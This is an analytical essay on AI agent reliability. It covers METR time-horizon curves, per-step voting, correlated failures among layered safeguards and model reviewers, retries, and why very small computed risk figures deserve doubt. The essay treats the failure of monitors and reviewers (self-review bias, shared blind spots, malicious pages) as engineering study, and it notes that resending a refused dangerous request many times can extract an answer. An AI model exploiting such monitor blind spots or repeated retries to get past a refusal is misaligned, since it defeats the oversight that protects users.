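For 80% success, the predicted fraction of the 50% horizon is 0.32. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, which gives a fraction of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise in the data. For 99% success, the fraction is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145, or about 1/70, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds.

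Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the failure rate was exactly constant, and he noted one exception. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

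### A failure rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. The chance of success is

S(t) = exp(-(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. At k = 0.6, for instance, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

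Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard rate at every point, but their k was no closer to the human value. A change in λ alone multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the 99% horizon has stayed the same small fraction of the 50% horizon as both have grown.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded him. He was persuaded because the added parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. He put its typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

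METR's data don't establish that an agent becomes more dependable the longer it works. They include success rates on tasks of different lengths, but not when during a task the agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern of success rates. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, with a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would take it from 58% to 12%. The overall hazard rate seems to fall because the long tasks it completes are nearly all easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are nearly the same thing in these data. An operator therefore has no good reason to relax supervision in the third hour just because the first two went well.

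### How long is a task that an agent almost always completes?

Under the Weibull curve, the horizon for success rate p is

T_p = T50 × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k).

When k = 0.6, the 99% success horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon (0.0145 raised to the power 1.667). It would be about 1/110 at k = 0.9 and 1/70 under a constant failure rate.

A third candidate is METR's own log-logistic curve, in which the odds of failure multiply by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6, which makes the factor e^0.6, or about 1.8. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 1 to 99 at the 99% horizon. Going from the first to the second takes about 7.7 halvings of task length (ln(99)/0.6), so the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

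METR's graph reached a 50% horizon of 16 hours in 2026, when METR added Anthropic's model Mythos, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The table converts this into horizons for higher success rates, assuming the curves still have the shape they had for earlier models.

| Success rate | Constant rate | Log-logistic (slope 0.6) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
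|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 20 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The log-logistic and Weibull columns nearly agree at 80%, where METR has plenty of data, and differ more where it has little. Ord says the two curves differ twentyfold at 99%. The typical values in the table differ about sixfold at 99% and 19-fold at 99.9%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the slopes used.

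The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven, with a slight overall advantage for the log-logistic. He estimated that telling the curves apart on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 of them. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. The Weibull curve for humans, with a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about 0.06 seconds, which is a reason to doubt the curve at that level of reliability.

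The uncertainty is smaller when we express it as a delay. If the curves keep their shape as horizons grow, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does under a constant failure rate, eight under the log-logistic curve and ten under the Weibull. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, those delays are about 3.6, 4.5 and 5.9 years. Faster progress shortens them proportionally.

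Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. That goes slightly too far, since each of these curves links the horizons at different success rates, but he is right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on benchmarks are much longer than those in real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

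Naam's evidence also allows a rough test of the curves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, which would give 21% for the longer tasks, far below 35%. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 31% and the log-logistic 32%, which are closer but still too low. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, a fall of about the same shape. Errors in the time estimates may explain some of the flatness, because they put some short tasks in the long group and some long tasks in the short group. Success also varied greatly with the type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing code for the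 systems that run finished models.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

Repairing errors can affect the chance of failure differently depending on when the repair happens. Suppose an agent makes an error on 0.1% of steps, a check immediately catches and undoes some of those errors, and any error it misses is fatal.

| Share of errors caught | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
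| None | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten lets the agent work ten times as long with the same reliability. The success rate still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, because the check only reduces the error rate.

The decay can stop if the agent can still repair an error after moving on. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance at each step of moving from one to the other. Suppose an agent goes off track on 0.1% of steps and, once off track, has a 10% chance per step of noticing and getting back. Over a long task, the share of time it spends off track settles at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. The agent therefore has about a 99% chance of being on track at the end of 1,000 steps or a million, even though it will make about 1,000 errors over a million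 steps. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test and has not shown that it fits real systems.

Coding agents come closest to this picture because they can run tests and return to a saved version. They fit it less well when an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The risk of failure then compounds with each step, but only at the rate of irreversible errors. If one step in a million does irreversible damage, the chance of avoiding it is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but 37% over a million.

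### Voting on each step

A vote can stop an error before it has any effect. Suppose three copies of a model answer the same question, each with a 1% chance of error, and the agent takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%, provided that the three err independently, which the next section examines. Over 1,000 steps, a single copy has a 0.004% chance of making no error, three voters have a 74% chance, and five have a 99% chance.

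Voting at each step works much better than comparing finished results, because a vote removes an error before the next step builds on it. If three agents each work through the 1,000 steps alone, nearly every run contains an error somewhere, and no two runs are likely to match.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n - 1 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost every time with more. The paper used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

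Their system, MAKER, made a separate request to the model for each move. The request contained the general strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

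p^k / (p^k + (1 - p)^k).

This is because if you swap the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead, you get one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 - p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins.

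| Lead required (k) | Million-step success, 1% error per vote | Million-step success, 0.1% error per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.9999% |

At a 1% error rate, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 99, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger. The compute needed per step therefore grows very slowly with task length.

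Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Its error rate on short answers was around one in 1,000, and a lead of three votes was enough for their target of 95% success. The run got every move right. If they had accepted the first answer each time, their chance of finishing without a mistake would have been less than one in 10^455 at an error rate of one in 1,000.

The theory treats all steps as alike, but a few were not. One needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate jumped to about 10% in answers longer than about 700. Without this rule, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. In an earlier pilot test, the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and found none that went wrong both times, but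 by the rule of three that result is compatible with up to about 300 such steps in a million.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers put the winning strategy in every request, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each step had one right answer, which MAKER could recognise by exact comparison, and a few lines of text held all the information needed for the next step. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could also measure the error rate in advance and choose k to match. Voting had no effect on the outside world. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, so the run is evidence about long chains of model calls, not about the difficulty of the problem.

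Work on a legal contract or a large program has few of these properties. Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so the votes would be spread across many answers unless another model judged which ones were equivalent, and that model would make errors too. Someone also has to divide the work into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with a version that splits long multiplications into steps by itself, but they leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided this way.

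Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and its wrong votes agree, voting until one answer leads by three reduces its chance of success on that step to 23%. A task with one such step fails at least 77% of the time, even if voting prevents every error on the other million steps.

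## Do several safeguards fail independently?

Engineers seldom rely on a single safeguard. An AI agent's action may have to pass a filter, a second model's review and a person's approval before it takes effect. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through the stack only where the holes line up. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful actions and the misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A third such check reduces this to one in a million.

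If two checks aren't independent, the chance that both miss an action is the first check's 1% miss rate times the chance that the second misses an action the first has missed. Those actions are probably harder to catch than most, so the second chance is usually above 1%. If both checks miss exactly the same actions, it is 100%, and the second check adds nothing.

### Common causes and the beta factor

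In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a weakness. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of such failures, and the first guideline on modelling them appeared in a 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest model uses one extra number, the beta factor β, which is the share of each check's misses that come from a cause common to both. If p is the chance that a check misses, the common cause defeats both checks with probability βp. Each check also misses for reasons of its own with probability (1 - β)p, and those misses are independent. So

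chance that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 - β)p)^2.

If p is 1% and β is 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. The pair misses more than ten times as often as it would if the checks were fully independent, even though nine tenths of each check's misses are independent. The table extends the formula to three checks that share the same cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks | Three checks |
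|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

Adding more checks can't bring the combined failure probability below βp. At a β of 10%, adding a third check improves the pair by about 8%, while cutting β to 1% improves it more than fivefold.

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* applies the model to two redundant disks. With a β of 8%, the chance of losing both within a year is 0.0016, compared with 0.0003 in a calculation that ignores the common cause.

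The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a common cause defeats every check at once, and engineers often have to choose β by judgement. The layers around an agent can also share weaknesses in more ways than disks can. The agent and its reviewer may use the same model, read the same malicious web page, lack the same fact or depend on the same faulty server, which can also make failures arrive in batches across a fleet.

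### Programs that different people wrote

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming as a way to create independence. Separate teams would write the same program, all the versions would run side by side, and the majority answer would be used. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

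Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together.

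Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. Others overlooked one way three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Compilers and tests may also remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

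Voting still reduced the average failure rate about 18-fold, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs that vote, according to Knight and Leveson in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students at UCLA had attacked their experiment. The critics called the programming casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and said their own more disciplined study had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA papers reported no test of independence, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, which had reached the same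 conclusion as theirs and had one of the critics on its team. Their argument was stronger on the narrow question of independence. They claimed only that calculations assuming independence could be far too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless.

The critics argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar mistakes at once. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has failed too, which is true of a missile interceptor. But their original paper mentions that Swedish railway signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed. An agent that can stop and ask a person is more like the railway. Disagreement between its checks causes a delay, and the dangerous cases are those where all the checks approve the same bad action.

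In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

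Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, while the worst failed on 419 inputs, and the averages imply that nearly all the failing trios were close to that figure. One shared mistake would produce this pattern, because a trio is wrong whenever at least two of its members make that mistake. Voting corrected the failures of the rare, very bad program (the worst failed 10,469 times) but couldn't correct an error that about 18 of the 48 programs seem to have shared.

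### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a larger set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

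Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of 130 models grew more alike as the models became more capable. They corrected for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself, and found that harder questions explained little of the trend. Mislabelled questions might explain some of it, because when the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

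Code gives the opposite result, with stronger models failing less alike than weaker ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Many weaker models chose the same slow method and ran out of time on large inputs, while the strongest avoided it. Programs from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than chance predicts, especially on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. Whether models fail more alike as they improve therefore seems to depend on the task, but both groups of studies found that errors were far from independent.

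Neither set of models included the newest ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They measured how alike two models are by compressing their answers to ordinary open-ended prompts together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. On the benchmarks, the least alike pairs exceeded the chance rate of shared errors by about half as much as the most alike pairs did. Similarity in the answers' meanings barely predicted shared errors. Nobody has yet shown that using the compression measure to choose models makes a better panel.

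Statisticians express such correlation as an equivalent number of independent votes. If n voters have an average correlation ρ, their combined vote is about as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

independent voters. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. The table applies the formula to three sets of measurements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied models that grade text, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had models sort software, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with typical figures for people.

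| Panel | Average correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine model judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five models sorting software | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Three models forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three people forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

The software figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts all agreement, including cases where the models are right. The formula also measures how steady a vote is, not how often it is wrong. *Odds Law* proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding votes doesn't help in those situations. If there are none, the error rate approaches zero even when the members' errors are correlated.

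Different models often make the same mistakes on real question sets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but majority voting does not identify which one.

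### A model that checks another model

How well a reviewing model works as a safeguard depends on how often it misses the errors that the reviewed model actually makes, and its general accuracy doesn't show this. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

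The problem is worst when a model reviews itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds ratios, a reviewer that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

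Repeating a review doesn't catch errors that the reviewer always misses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own chance α of passing a check. A wrong answer passes k checks by the same reviewer with probability α^k, and the overall miss rate is the average of α^k over all the wrong answers. If a reviewer always accepts 5% of the wrong answers and accepts each of the others 5% of the time, the miss rate is 9.75% after one check and about 5.2% after two, and further checks can't bring it below 5%.

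| Reviews by the same model | Wrong answers that pass every review | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 5% | Practically zero |

The extra reviews remove the reviewer's random misses but leave its systematic ones. Using several different verifiers can reduce the systematic misses, but *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that this takes a lot of computation because every verifier has to read every answer. To decide whether to add a different model, an engineer should compare it with another review by the original model, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) does, rather than with no extra review.

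### What a retry cures

A simple retry sends the same request to the same model again. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated reviews. If an agent always fails on 5% of tasks and fails 5% of the time on the rest, one retry cuts its failure rate from 9.75% to 5.2%, and further retries barely help.

Retries fix failures caused by an unlucky sample, a dropped connection or a briefly overloaded server, but failures recur when they are caused by a missing fact, an ambiguous instruction, a permission the agent doesn't have or a malicious page that it will read again. The GPT-5 agent in the first section failed all ten runs on about 22% of its tasks, which shows how common repeated failures can be. Even a server fault may recur if the service keeps sending a user to the same server, as Anthropic's did.

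Advice on building agents often assumes that a retry will fix an error. An O'Reilly article describes a chain of ten agents, each right 98% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 82% of the time. If a check between agents catches 90% of errors and retries fix them, each step is right 99.8% of the time and the chain succeeds 98% of the time. This calculation assumes that retries fix every caught error. If they fix only half, each step is right 98.9% of the time and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The article recommends checking that each output has the right format. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't catch a correctly formatted refund for the wrong amount.

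Retrying until a check passes also selects wrong answers that the check mistakenly accepts. Suppose the check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. On a task where the model is right half the time, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a task where it is right 1% of the time, 91% are. The hardest tasks therefore go through the most retries and end with the least reliable answers.

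Retrying also adds risk when a single bad outcome can cause harm. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, software that resends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If a payment went through but the confirmation got lost, retrying may send the payment twice.

### Which differences between safeguards help

Permission limits have the strongest justification, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. They fail if someone configures them wrongly or leaves another route open, which has little to do with a model's errors in reasoning.

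Ordinary code is nearly as well supported as a safeguard for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as a maximum payment. Persuasive text might fool both an agent and a model reviewer, but it doesn't affect a comparison of two numbers. This advantage shrinks if the same model writes the code and the check. Ron and colleagues' programs in three languages shared a mistake, so a model that misunderstands a specification may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

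A human reviewer could plausibly provide a more independent check, but the evidence for this is less direct. People's forecasting errors correlate much less with one another than models' do. That doesn't measure how often a person and a model miss the same harmful action, and a person who reads the model's explanation before deciding no longer judges independently.

Using different models helps somewhat. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the style of the prompt hardly mattered. The best pair of models was right on 97% of problems, but the stronger of the two alone was right on 98%, so replacing a weak model may help more than adding a reviewer.

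An engineer can test for a shared weakness by running both checks on the same known failures and counting the ones that both miss. A small test can reveal a large overlap but can't confirm a tiny one. If two checks each miss 1% of 1,000 known failures and never miss the same one, the rule of three still allows a joint miss rate of 0.3%. That is 30 times the 0.01% expected if the checks fail independently. Showing that the pair misses no more than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 known failures with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* shows that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

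## How far can a very small computed probability be trusted?

If five checks each miss 1% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, all five will miss only one harmful action in ten billion. No practical test could confirm that figure, so trusting it means trusting the assumption that the checks share no weakness.

### What an idealised model is for

An idealised model is a deliberately simplified mathematical description, such as one that treats all trials as independent and alike. Every such model gets something wrong about real systems, but it can still be useful.

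A probability model can give an upper bound on the chance of failure. If an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of any mistake is at most the sum, 10%. This sum ignores links between mistakes and the agent's ability to repair them, but neither can raise the chance of a failed task above 10%.

A model can also serve as a baseline to test against. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicted. That prediction was useful whether or not anyone believed in independence, because the gap measured how much the programs had in common. Ord's half-life model for AI agents was useful in the same way, even though he later dropped its assumption of a constant hazard rate.

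Changing a model's assumptions one at a time shows which ones most affect the result. Williams and colleagues did this with their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which could have been wrong because users' requests had changed or because the simulation differed from the live service. After the release, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Any difference between the rewritten and original replies had to come from the simulation, so they could trace most of the large errors to it.

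None of these uses requires the model's figure to be true. Reading it as the real chance of an event does, and that is riskier when the figure is small. Suppose a model leaves out a cause that produces one failure in a million uses. The omission hardly matters if the model gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, but if it gives 1 in a billion, the missing cause adds a thousand times more risk than everything in the model.

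### Adding the chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. A safety study that puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

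Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of one in a billion per use, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the system fails once in 100 uses. The case where the calculation is right contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the overall failure probability. The case where it is wrong contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the computed figure.

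The table applies the same doubt to other computed figures.

| Computed probability | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| One in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

Doubt about the calculation makes no practical difference to the first row but accounts for nearly all of the probability in the last two. Once the computed figure is far below 1 in 100,000, lowering it further is pointless unless someone also finds a reason to trust the calculation more.

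A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. An argument can also fail because its model is too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The theory can also be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

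A flawed argument doesn't make a disaster likely, though. One safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. The accelerator had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion.

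Several independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with safeguards, a shared weakness makes this more likely. If a tenth of the flaws would affect both arguments, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

For a disaster that can happen only once, there is little other evidence, but an AI service can collect evidence from its many uses. In the worked example, the failure probability of 1 in 100,000 is an average of two cases: a 99.9% chance that the system fails once in a billion uses and a 0.1% chance that it fails once in 100. A system that fails once in 100 uses would have only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 uses without a failure.

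Such a test still leaves doubt about smaller failure rates. The conservative Bayesian method, which assumes the worst case that fits the stated confidence, then puts the chance that the next run fails at about 1 in 2.7 million. Reducing the part of that chance due to doubt to one in a billion would take about 370,000 clean runs, compared with three billion under the rule of three. This reduction in runs depends on the initial 99.9% confidence and on a test that resembles real use.

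### Is the correction just another guess?

Both numbers in the correction are guesses, and they largely determine the result. If the chance of a serious mistake is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the failure rate after a mistake is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, the correction could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion.

One reply is that leaving out the correction also amounts to a guess that the calculation cannot be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk that draws on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, adds that risk managers routinely work with rough and disputed probabilities. They have no alternative when doing nothing is an option.

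Another reply is to rearrange the formula to find what someone must believe to accept the small figure. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume that without further argument. Similarly, an engineer who claims a failure rate of about one in a billion, and admits a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, must believe that the system would fail less than about once in a million uses even if the calculation were wrong. Colleagues can check that belief, and often they will find nothing to support it.

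Uncertainty about a probability near 50% could lower the risk as easily as raise it. But a computed figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so nearly any mistake that matters means the real risk is higher. This is clearest with the most extreme figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the collider's safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. That may be right if the physics is right, but nobody is that sure of the physics.

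Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed too. Using a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure if the estimate rests on a mistake, they raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to one in a million. Someone who gives this reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the original estimate to about one in ten million.

The argument is more convincing as a reason to reject a tiny figure than as a way to calculate a new one. Companies sometimes follow it without using numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

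### What happened to the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident of January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

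The fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*. It lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about one per 68 missions. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million at the managers' estimated rate and 39% at the engineers'. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Even the lowest rate in that range is about 180 times the managers' figure.

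The risk also changed as NASA learned from its flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, used a late version of the agency's risk model, informed by 30 years of flying, to estimate the risk of earlier missions. Orr (2015), in a review of errors in the Shuttle's flight software, reports the study's estimate for the first mission as 1 in 12. Even the engineers' estimate would have been far too low for that flight.

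Feynman thought the history of similar rockets was a better starting point than the managers' confidence. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He estimated 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two such boosters. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

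The commission's evidence also included a useful model whose predictions officials trusted too much. Hot gas had eroded the rubber sealing rings in the boosters on some earlier flights. To predict how deep the damage would go, NASA assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to fit data from a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, and others were half as high. The model matched a case where gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed a safety factor of three.

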